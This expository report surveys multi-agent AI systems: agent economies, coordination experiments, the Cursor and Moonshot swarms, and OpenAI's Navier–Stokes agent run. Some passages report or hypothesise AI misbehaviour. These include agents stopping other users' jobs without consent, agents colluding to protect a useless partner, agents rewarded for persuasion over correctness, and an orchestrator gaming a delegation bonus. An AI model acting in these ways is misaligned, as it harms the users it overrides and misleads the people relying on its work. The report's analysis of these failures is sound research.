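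This rule also pushes bids towards the value of the work. In the example, a better solver could enter with a bid of 5.1 and still profit, and others could then outbid it until little profit remained. Qi and colleagues proved that bids approach the value of the best possible specialist if situations recur, payoffs stay stable and near-best newcomers keep appearing. The last condition is demanding for superintelligence, because the theorem assumes that new agents of the required ability will appear, with no account of where they come from.

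### What the economy achieved

The researchers tested their system on five kinds of task. They limited each agent, for instance to one tool or a very short answer, and compared the economy with agents that had no such limits.

| Task | Agent economy | Unrestricted agent | Several agents without a market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, % correct (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9 on average, 57.0 in the best run | 51.9 | – |
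| Financial research, % correct | 52.5 on average, 65.0 in the best run | 45.0 | 50.0 (debate) |
| Scientific research, % correct | 8.5 on average, 20.0 in the best run | 1.8 on average, 5.0 in the best run | – |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 | – |
| Data-transfer cost in dollars (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 | 999 (best of many attempts) |

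The headline result in mathematics, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, comes from the best run, and the average run did worse than one unrestricted agent. The financial test had only 20 questions, so the economy's average lead over a group of debating agents is half a question. The savings on data transfer are more impressive, because the economy needed 30 rounds of work, while the unrestricted system, a program that repeatedly improves code, had 300.

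It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the market. On the financial questions, removing the auctions lowered the average score from 52.5% to 48.0%. Removing the altered copies of rich agents lowered it to 33.5%, and removing the amended versions of failed agents lowered it to 26.0%. This suggests that trial and error with prompts raised the score more than bidding did.

Qi and colleagues argue that a central orchestrator becomes a bottleneck as the number of agents grows, but they did not run an orchestrated team for comparison. Their experiments therefore can't show that an economy does better than a group with somebody in charge.

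The economy organised itself in ways that no one had specified. One early success on the scientific tasks took ten steps and involved all five types of agent, with repeated checking. A later one took only three steps, although 14 agents were available, because the agent doing the derivations had acquired a prompt with instructions to check its own work. The researchers also tested whether an agent with access to every tool would take over the financial economy. Its numbers grew briefly and then fell back to one, while the number of specialists kept growing.

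Nobody directs the decisions inside this economy, but the researchers set its rules by choosing the reward, the rent and the size of the population. When they raised the rent tenfold, or made the rewards much smaller or larger, the average mathematics score fell to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

### What trade can add

A simpler kind of market auctions each whole task to one agent. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) calculates how well such auctions would allocate tasks among language models. In 100,000 randomly chosen groups of two, five or ten models, the vast majority of auctions kept more than 95% of the best possible value. On the set of prompts where a central rule of always using the best overall model worked worst, that rule captured 6% of the possible value, while the auction captured 96%.

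These figures assume that the models bid as economic theory predicts. More importantly, "the best possible value" here is the value from giving each task to the model that does it best, so even a perfect auction of this kind cannot beat the pooled results of the same models working separately. To produce synergy, a market has to combine several agents' work on one task, as the chain of planner, solver and checker does.

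Agents might also fail to trade when trade would help them. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model two agents that share a fixed stock of money. Agent A gets *a* units of benefit per dollar when it makes something for itself, which lets it keep the dollar, and *b* units when it buys from agent B. If A spends a share *p* of its money at B, and B spends a share *q* at A, then A's long-run benefit per round is

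q × [p × b + (1 − p) × a] / (p + q)

Suppose B spends everything at A, so q = 1. If A never buys, it ends up with all the money and gets a benefit of *a*. If A buys everything from B, it holds half the money on average and gets *b*/2. A therefore benefits from buying only if B's product is at least twice as good per dollar as its own. If B spends less at A, B's product must be even better. With three or more agents, some stable outcomes have far more powerful agents contributing nothing to weaker ones, because the weaker ones never buy from them.

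The model is too simple for the factor of two to be a realistic prediction. It holds spending habits fixed and treats home production as if it cost no money, whereas a real agent has to pay for computing power either way. But it does illustrate a more general problem. In the two-agent model, not trading is always a stable outcome, even when both agents would be better off trading.

### Separate agents, shared resources

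Experiments without prices show how badly agents can do when each looks after its own user. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The users had to share a scarce resource:

- 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget of computing for jobs of unequal importance.
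- Four programmers wanted their fixes merged into a shared codebase before a deadline.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people placed a joint food order or made a joint booking.

The teams did worse than the single coordinator in all four settings. The results for Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models, were:

| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can send messages |
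|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, when details arrive over several calls: urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

For joint orders and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. When teams using Opus 5 shared a computing budget but couldn't send messages, they achieved only 7% of the best value.

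Larger teams had trouble getting their members to act. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the number sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16. Some agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so behavior that helped the group could harm the affected users.

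*Worse Together* is strong evidence that conversation alone doesn't coordinate agents with different interests. It is weaker evidence against markets. The agents couldn't buy computing time or appointments from one another, so an agent with a trivial job had no reason to give up its share. The scenarios were also small enough for one agent to read every request, and markets have the least advantage when a coordinator can know everything relevant.

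Better results did not always require a leader. Appointing one helped with the computing budget, but at the clinic Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent clearer instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call. The success rate for Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the original coordinator's 84.3%.

### A society with nothing to trade

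The largest natural experiment with agents that have no central direction is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. More than two million agents have registered. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems there to see whether the agents would solve them together.

Discussion threads reached the right answer to 0.14% of 2,158 very hard exam questions, while two leading models working alone solved 7.0% and 15.7%. The threads scored so low mainly because 98.4% of the questions received no comments. On the 35 that did, the threads got 8.6% right.

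The agents mostly failed to take part even when the tasks were easier, so difficulty was not the main obstacle. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level mathematics problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three got no response, but 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were correct. In another test, agents only had to continue counting from the last number in a thread, and 35 of the 50 threads got no reply.

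*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of interaction in 1.3 million ordinary posts. More than 91% of authors never returned to their own threads, and only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Studies of overall patterns can give a more favourable impression. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), for example, finds that Moltbook shows many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. Agents can evidently reproduce these regularities without working on anything together.

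Moltbook shows that a huge population of agents doesn't become collectively intelligent just because its members can talk to each other. It doesn't test Hayek's idea, because the agents earned nothing by answering. They took part because an instruction file told them to check the site about every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that changing firm limits, such as how often agents could post, altered behaviour immediately. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became an explicit step in their checklist.

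### Market failures and how far rules can fix them

An economy of agents that uses prices has the familiar failures of human markets. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested behaviour leads to good results, offers remedies for some of them.

Buyers often can't tell good offers from bad ones, or never see the good ones. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, negotiated with the businesses' agents, and paid them. The best models came close to the ideal result only when search worked perfectly, and performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models favoured the first proposal they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable as quality.

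A market could remove the reward for speed by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them all at once. *Worse Together* supports this kind of remedy. In the joint orders, agents often completed a purchase before reading messages from the others. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73.1% succeeded when payment was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5% when the runs were simply repeated.

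An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. An agent that fills a shared computing budget with unimportant jobs leaves less for everyone else and pays nothing for it. Charging agents for their use of the budget, for example through the auction with equal allowances, would fix this, because an agent that spent its allowance on trivial work would have less for urgent work. It is much harder to charge for effects that nobody has anticipated, such as a crash caused by many agents reacting to the same signal.

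Identical agents are especially likely to interfere with each other because they tend to make the same choice from the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents that all saw the same record could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using one model averaged 6.00 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a way to choose differently. Another model showed no change because its agents made the same choice in every condition.

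**Collusion.** Bankruptcy removes a useless agent that acts alone, but colluding agents can protect it. In the earlier example, the checker paid the solver 7. Suppose a "reviewer" outbids the checker by paying the solver 7.1, does nothing, and then receives 7 from the checker. The reviewer loses 0.1 each time and would eventually go bankrupt. But if the solver secretly covers the loss, the pair still pays 5 and receives 7, for a profit of 2 before rent. Qi and colleagues proved that bankruptcy is sure to eliminate colluding agents only if every group of them that could survive loses money in its dealings with outsiders. Otherwise the group may persist or even become a monopoly.

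Copies of one model might collude more easily than human firms, because each can guess what the others will do without sending a message. Rules that reward individuals for bidding honestly may fail when bidders coordinate, so a market would also need someone to look for suspicious payment patterns.

Even with good mechanism design, someone still has to recognise good results. In the mathematics experiments, rewards depended on known correct answers, and agents that did bad work eventually lost money. If buyers can't check an answer, agents can earn more by being persuasive than by being right, and the market will select for persuasion. An economy of agents therefore has the best chance of exceeding human ability where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with proofs that a machine can verify or programs that have thorough tests.

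## What does central direction allow when the members are copies of one model?

The alternative to a market is to put one agent in charge. Human firms do this, but a chief executive can't read everything employees write and can't be sure they all want what the firm wants. If the employees were copies of one AI model, both problems might shrink, and one leader might be able to direct a much larger group.

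### Why human organisations have layers

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate work so well. His answer, as summarised in AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm*, is that buying on a market costs more than the price, because buyers also have to search, bargain, guard trade secrets and enforce contracts. A firm avoids some of these costs by having a manager direct the work. But firms can't grow without limit, because overheads rise and an overwhelmed manager makes more mistakes.

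Central direction also requires fewer communication links. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a hub needs only n links to reach n members, while members who all communicate directly need n(n − 1). For 100 members, that is 100 links against 9,900. But the hub has to handle all 100 links, and by one estimate people can consciously reason about as little as 60 bits of information per second.

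Human firms therefore add layers of management. Suppose a firm has 10,000 workers and nobody supervises more than ten people. It needs 1,111 managers in four layers (1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1). If each manager below the top passes on a tenth of what they hear, the chief executive hears a thousandth of what the workers reported.

Managers also have to deal with conflicting interests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to a person with different motives. That person may withhold information or put their own interests first, so the firm has to pay for supervision.

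In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon gave another reason for building in layers. In his example, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, which takes 111 assemblies per watch, according to the University of Colorado's *Chapter 8*. If each step carries a 1% risk of interruption, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch on average, while Hora needs about 1,200.

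Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are stronger than those between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* explains that he used "hierarchy" for any system of nested parts, whether or not one part commands another. So even a group with perfect communication and no conflicts of interest would have good reason to build large things from parts that work on their own.

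### Which limits weaken for copies

| Limit in a human firm | What changes with copies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The leader reads slowly | The leader can read a long report in seconds | Its context window is limited |
| Employees have their own aims | Copies start with the same trained dispositions | They share any flaws, and their instructions may conflict |
| New staff need training | An operator can fork an agent, copying its whole context | The two copies learn different things from then on |
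| Workers can't easily explain what they know | Logs record what each copy read and did | Rare situations may be missing from any record |

Genewein and colleagues conclude that a leader of AI agents could almost literally talk to every employee. Such an organisation would need fewer layers of management and have less bureaucratic friction.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model how much a leader's capacity matters. A headquarters oversees N local units and can process information about K of them. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a local manager's extra effort by λ. The share of that value which the manager could achieve alone is α. If the units are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more than local ownership when

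λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Suppose there are 100 units and α = 0.2. If headquarters can process only ten units, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable before the formula guarantees that centralising is better. If it can process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. Central ownership can also be better below the threshold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The model describes people who work harder when they own something, so it applies to copies mainly through the N/K term.

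Companies have already used ordinary computers to centralise some decisions. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields chain used software at its headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, which cookies it should promote and when it should call in extra staff, and store managers carried out the plan.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even if AI makes all of them. A distant controller may react too slowly, as with a rover on Mars, and nobody can write instructions for every event in advance, so local agents need some freedom to act.

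### Patel's automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company run entirely by AI. He argues that people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on what AIs can do because they are digital. His example is Google under an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

The firm could copy its best engineers a million times, along with their skills and judgement, and copy whole teams that have worked well together. Copies of "AI Sundar" would replace all 30,000 middle managers, and could review every code change and answer every customer, all following one vision. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone, because its decisions are worth so much.

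Patel is only 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He thinks automated firms would probably be much larger than today's because, in Coase's theory, firms grow when internal coordination gets cheaper. But he sees limits to their growth, since any internal plan needs an outside test of success, which profits and losses now provide, and a firm that grows too large may drift away from what customers want. Patel also expects the principal-agent problem to vanish inside the firm but get worse between the firm and its human shareholders, who would know almost nothing compared with the AIs running it.

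The weakest claim is that one mind could absorb everything. If 200,000 copies each sent mega-Sundar one page a day, or about 500 tokens, it would receive 100 million tokens daily. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the context windows of leading models in 2025 at 200,000 to a million tokens, so a day's reports would fill at least a hundred of them.

Mega-Sundar could split the reports among a hundred copies of itself, but each copy would know only its own hundredth of the news. To combine what they know, the copies would have to write summaries, as middle managers do. One layer of fast, loyal summarisers is still a big improvement on several layers of people. A leader can also search the full records if it knows what to look for.

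Patel says the copies could merge what they learn through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to the weights. He predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". But he suggests in a footnote that copies may do better if they keep communicating in discrete tokens, because a narrow channel forces them to compress information into insight.

### Shared weights, separate contexts

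Sharing weights doesn't keep copies up to date with one another. If one agent finds that a customer has changed an order, the others will keep filling the old order until someone tells them.

Forking an agent along with its context avoids misunderstandings at the start but leaves less room for new work. If an agent has used 800,000 tokens of a million-token window, each fork has only 200,000 left. Starting a fresh copy with a short brief instead leaves plenty of room, but the copy has only the brief to work from, so much of an orchestrator's skill lies in deciding what to include.

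### Cursor's swarm

In July 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, published a test of a centrally directed swarm. The swarm, which Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, has two main roles. Planners split a goal into pieces and delegate them, sometimes to other planners. Workers carry out the pieces. Because planners never write code, their context doesn't fill up with details. Workers never plan, so they can use all of their context for one narrow job. Other agents then merge and review the results.

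Lin suspects that the swarm scales well mainly because it uses context efficiently, and less because the agents work in parallel. Lin thinks a single agent drifts on a long project because it has to keep track of the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current step.

Cursor asked its old and new swarms to rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust, using only the 835-page manual, without access to the internet, the original code or its tests. Cursor measured how many of several million test queries the new database answered correctly. It tried four combinations of models, including two in which a leading model planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work.

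| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Score after four hours, across model combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Final score, Opus 4.8 planning for Composer 2.5 | 97% | 100% |
| Final score, Fable 5 planning for Composer 2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planning for Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 in both roles | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
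| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |

The new swarm eventually scored 100% with the other two combinations as well. Cursor paused the old Grok 4.5 run before it reached two hours because it was spiralling out of control. By then its agents had saved 68,000 sets of changes, about 70 times the new swarm's pace, but much of this work was agents getting in one another's way.

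Grok 4.5 filled both roles in that run, so every agent was a copy of the same model. The copies still built three separate packages for handling SQL, the database's query language. Lin calls it "split-brain design" when two planners, unaware of each other, build the same thing in different ways. Identical weights didn't prevent it, because neither planner could see the other's decision.

Cursor changed how the agents coordinate:

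- Planners make design decisions themselves and must not let two branches of the plan decide the same question.
- Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the code that depends on a decision contains a link to it. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents.
- When two workers change the same file, a neutral agent merges their work. Workers who tried to do this themselves tended to overwrite the other's changes or abandon their own.
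- If a file grows too large, the system blocks changes to it until an outside agent has split it up.
- Agents may break core code if they leave a comment explaining why. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, then reports errors wherever other code needs to change.

Splitting large files and keeping design questions within one branch make the project more nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The agents also maintain a "Field Guide", a shared folder of surprising discoveries, and every new agent receives its index at the start. The folder has a line limit, so agents must choose what to pass on. The guide gives the copies a little shared context without changing their weights.

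One reviewer may see a worker's whole record, another only the result and a third only the codebase, and some use different models. Lin reports that no single approach catches everything but that reviewers who miss different things complement one another. Cursor introduced these changes together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of each one.

The cheapest of the four runs used Opus 4.8 to plan and Composer 2.5 to work, and cost $1,339, of which $411 went to the workers. The most expensive used GPT-5.5 for everything and cost $10,565, of which $9,373 went to the workers. Lin's explanation is that few moments in a large project need a leading model's intelligence, and that cheaper models can follow a sufficiently detailed plan.

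The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus run 2.6 billion. Using fewer tokens therefore seems to account for more than a factor of five in the roughly 23-fold difference in worker costs, and paying less per token for about a factor of four. The article, however, attributes the difference almost entirely to Composer's lower price.

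A better planner didn't always save money either. Fable 5 used fewer planning tokens than Opus 4.8, but its Composer workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's, and the whole run cost $2,234.

Cursor was testing its own product and also makes Composer, so it benefits from the conclusion that cheap workers are good enough. The models had very probably seen SQLite's public source code in training, which makes the task easier than building something new. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without a cheaper model, but graded those runs only informally. The experiment is good evidence that organisation matters, since the same models did much better in the new swarm, but it includes no graded comparison with a single agent.

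### Training a model to be an orchestrator

Cursor designed its swarm's rules by hand, whereas Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to decide when to create other agents and what to ask of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this the most openly documented industrial example of trained orchestration. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which together make up to 1,500 tool calls.

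Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training only the orchestrator, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a numerical reward. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Moonshot froze them because a task's outcome doesn't show which agent was responsible for it. One bad sub-agent can make a good plan fail, and a poor plan can succeed by luck. With the sub-agents fixed, training can concentrate on the orchestrator's choices.

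The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (sub-agents finishing their tasks) + (quality of the final result)

Rewarding only the final result can lead to "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator reverts to doing everything alone. The bonus for creating sub-agents encourages it to try delegating. But the orchestrator could collect that bonus by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot also rewards finished subtasks. The weights on these two bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the final result is rewarded.

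Moonshot sets the orchestrator's time limit in "critical steps". A stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 31 critical steps, although the agents perform 53 steps in total. A fourth sub-agent shortens the stage only if it takes over part of the longest job. If it takes half, the stage takes 16 critical steps.

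Moonshot reports the following scores (in %):

| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its history when its context fills | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard research questions) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (gathering many facts) | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose.

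On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 17.8 points higher than a single agent, which is the gain Moonshot emphasises. Clearing its history raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, which reduced the swarm's lead to 3.5. This fits Lin's suspicion that managing context matters more than parallel work. On WideSearch, the single agent did not clear its history, and Moonshot counted any task that overflowed the agent's context as a failure, so part of the swarm's lead there may also come from managing context better. Moonshot designed the third test to reward splitting up work.

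The speed gain is more convincing, since gathering many separate facts is easy to do in parallel. However, critical steps measure waiting time, not how much computing all the sub-agents use, so a swarm can finish sooner and still use more computing.

Running more agents at once doesn't guarantee a faster result. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 had the most sub-agents running at the same time, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depends on whether the orchestrator avoids repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

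### When delegation works

*Intelligent AI Delegation* uses research on human organisations to propose how agents should delegate work. Under its central rule, "contract-first decomposition", an agent should delegate a task only if it can check the result. If a task is too subjective or would take too many resources to check, the agent should keep splitting it until an available test can check each piece.

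Central direction, like a market for agents, works better for programming than for open-ended research. An argument can be wrong even when every paragraph looks sound, and dividing the work into smaller pieces may make the error harder to notice.

Before work starts, the agent in charge should also set out each role, the resource limits and how often it expects progress reports. It should be ready to reassign a task that is going badly, taking into account what the switch would waste.

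Tomašev and colleagues warn about the "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in experience or rank that hinders communication. A senior pilot may assume that a junior one knows something, and the junior may be afraid to ask. Copies of one model have equal ability, but an orchestrator that has read 50 documents can easily leave something crucial out of a worker's brief. Language models tend to follow instructions and please whoever gives them, so the worker may guess at the missing part instead of asking. In a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass on a slightly wrong instruction without questioning it. The researchers want agents to stop and ask for clarification when the context makes a request ambiguous.

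An orchestrator also needs an accurate idea of what its workers can do. Current models often overrate their own abilities, and an orchestrator that does so will probably overrate copies of itself too.

Delegation also adds work, because the orchestrator must write the brief, choose a worker and check the result. If a job takes two minutes, and briefing and checking take three, the orchestrator should do the job itself. Tomašev and colleagues call the point below which delegation isn't worthwhile the "complexity floor". Moonshot similarly phases out its bonuses for creating sub-agents during training, so that the trained orchestrator is free to work alone when that gives the better result.

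## What have the largest groups of agents achieved so far?

Moonshot's orchestrator directs up to 100 sub-agents. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It is hard to tell how much of this result was due to the number of agents.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

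OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that singularities can form. The agents constructed a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, in a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force. The run went as follows:

1. On September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had fallen, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others looked for a singularity.
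2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, with no outside force.
3. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium Prize Problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The researchers encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts.
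5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such prompts found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, needed another 17 hours to write the proof in the formal language Lean and check it.

All the agents that searched for the proof ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The model was still in training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through the search.

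The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Across 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were extremely long, most of the agents' output was their own work rather than communication. Most leading models of 2025 had context windows of a million tokens or fewer, so unless the new model's window was far larger, an agent couldn't fit even all of its own work in its context window.

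OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

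OpenAI explained how it assigned problems to groups, but not how the 10,000 agents in the successful group divided the work on the proof.

### What did the number of agents contribute?

OpenAI reported no run with fewer agents on the same problem. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems there, says he has no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI has not tried it because such runs are expensive. In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, the Chinese translation of a long interview by 许, Brown says OpenAI has not tried the problem with just one agent either. OpenAI's published measurements of an earlier model went up to only 16 agents.

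Brown regards a group of agents as a way to use more computing power for thinking without a longer wait. A model usually does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Several agents can think in parallel, though less efficiently, because no single agent has all the context.

Running 10,000 agents at once saved a lot of time. One agent working at their average pace would need about 100 years to produce 130 billion tokens. A single agent might need far fewer tokens, since it would not repeat work that another agent was doing. But even if a hundredth of the tokens were enough, it would need about a year instead of four days.

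Brown doubts that the agents achieved anything that one agent could not have achieved eventually. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and that the main reason for the success was a very powerful model. Brown works on multi-agent systems, so he has no obvious motive to understate their contribution, although OpenAI has a motive to advertise its new model.

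A 10% share of the credit is hard to interpret. If the model could solve the problem only with many copies, and a weaker model could not have solved it with any number, then the proof needed both the stronger model and the many copies. Brown's remark makes more sense as a prediction. He seems to expect that 10,000 copies of a weaker model would have failed, and that fewer copies of this one might have succeeded.

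How much extra agents help also depends on the problem. Brown says that mathematics is fairly easy to divide among agents and that searching the web is even easier. He suspects that 10,000 agents would not write a much better novel than a few would.

### Comparable results with fewer agents

OpenAI's Euler result is the closest available comparison with a smaller group. It took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 880,000 agent-hours, roughly 175 times as many. We can't tell from these figures how much the extra agents helped, because Navier–Stokes is a different problem, viscosity makes a singularity harder to produce, and the agents working on it started from the Euler solution. Still, the smaller group made a major discovery without help from the group of 10,000.

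A still smaller team was working on closely related problems at the same time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, announced three results the night before OpenAI's announcement. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that their rough drafts ran to about 245 pages. One result was a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they found it first. Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute the credit for Navier–Stokes because OpenAI began after hearing rumours about the pair's unpublished work and used the same broad approach. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release.

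Buckmaster wrote that the results mattered less than the fact that one mathematician with a language model could now achieve so much within a month. He did not say how many agents were involved, and one person using one model may run many instances of it. But the pair clearly had far fewer resources than OpenAI, and they had an expert choosing the direction.

Expert judgement may therefore replace much of the searching. Buckmaster wrote that almost nobody else was working on this approach. Someone who already knows which approach to take can skip most of the others, while a large group without that knowledge has to spread its agents over many. OpenAI's run also depended on human judgement, because its researchers noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising and moved their agents to that problem.

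### Training agents to work together

Cursor's programmers wrote the rules for its swarm by hand, whereas OpenAI tried to train its model to cooperate. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* in June 2025, Brown criticised most earlier work on groups of agents as too "heuristic", meaning that it relied on researchers' rules of thumb and would not improve much with more computing power. He based his own approach on a comparison with people in the Stone Age, who had much the same brains as people today but could not build a nuclear reactor. He attributes the difference to billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and he called the AI systems of 2025 "the cavemen of AI".

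According to Understanding AI's account of Brown's later interviews, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments that contain other agents. The agents have messaging tools, and the training encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown said this was very difficult at first because OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

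This also differs from Moonshot's method, which trained only the orchestrator. OpenAI's agents can learn to be good group members as well as good leaders. According to Brown, they divide up work, check one another and form hierarchies without being told to. OpenAI has not published how it rewards the agents or how it assigns credit among them.

After seeing the results, Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in October 2026 that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". He had expected people to need years to work out how to organise agents, much as they do when building a company. He now sees AI learning to organise work as an example of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general learning methods with enough computing power tend to overtake systems people have designed in detail.

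When Mollick asked Codex for ideas for an article, it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started 13 agents. He argues that agents have far fewer of the problems that human managers have to solve. He also notes that OpenAI imposed little structure on the Navier–Stokes run: a few groups, one change of direction, and Codex to pass ideas between the groups.

OpenAI's researchers gave the agents little structure, but they made some of the most important decisions. They chose the problems, made sure that some groups looked for a singularity, and decided when to concentrate on one target. The agents organised themselves within these well-chosen limits.

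Agents can also organise themselves badly. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an experiment in which researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a civilisation in the video game. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night. Dying carried little penalty, but the survivors gave up many of their ambitious plans. Four agents then spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of fertiliser and one block of wheat. This was one informal test with a vague goal, so it can't refute Mollick, but it suggests that agents organise themselves better when they can tell whether they are making progress, as they can in much of mathematics.

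### Self-organisation in the Hugging Face incident

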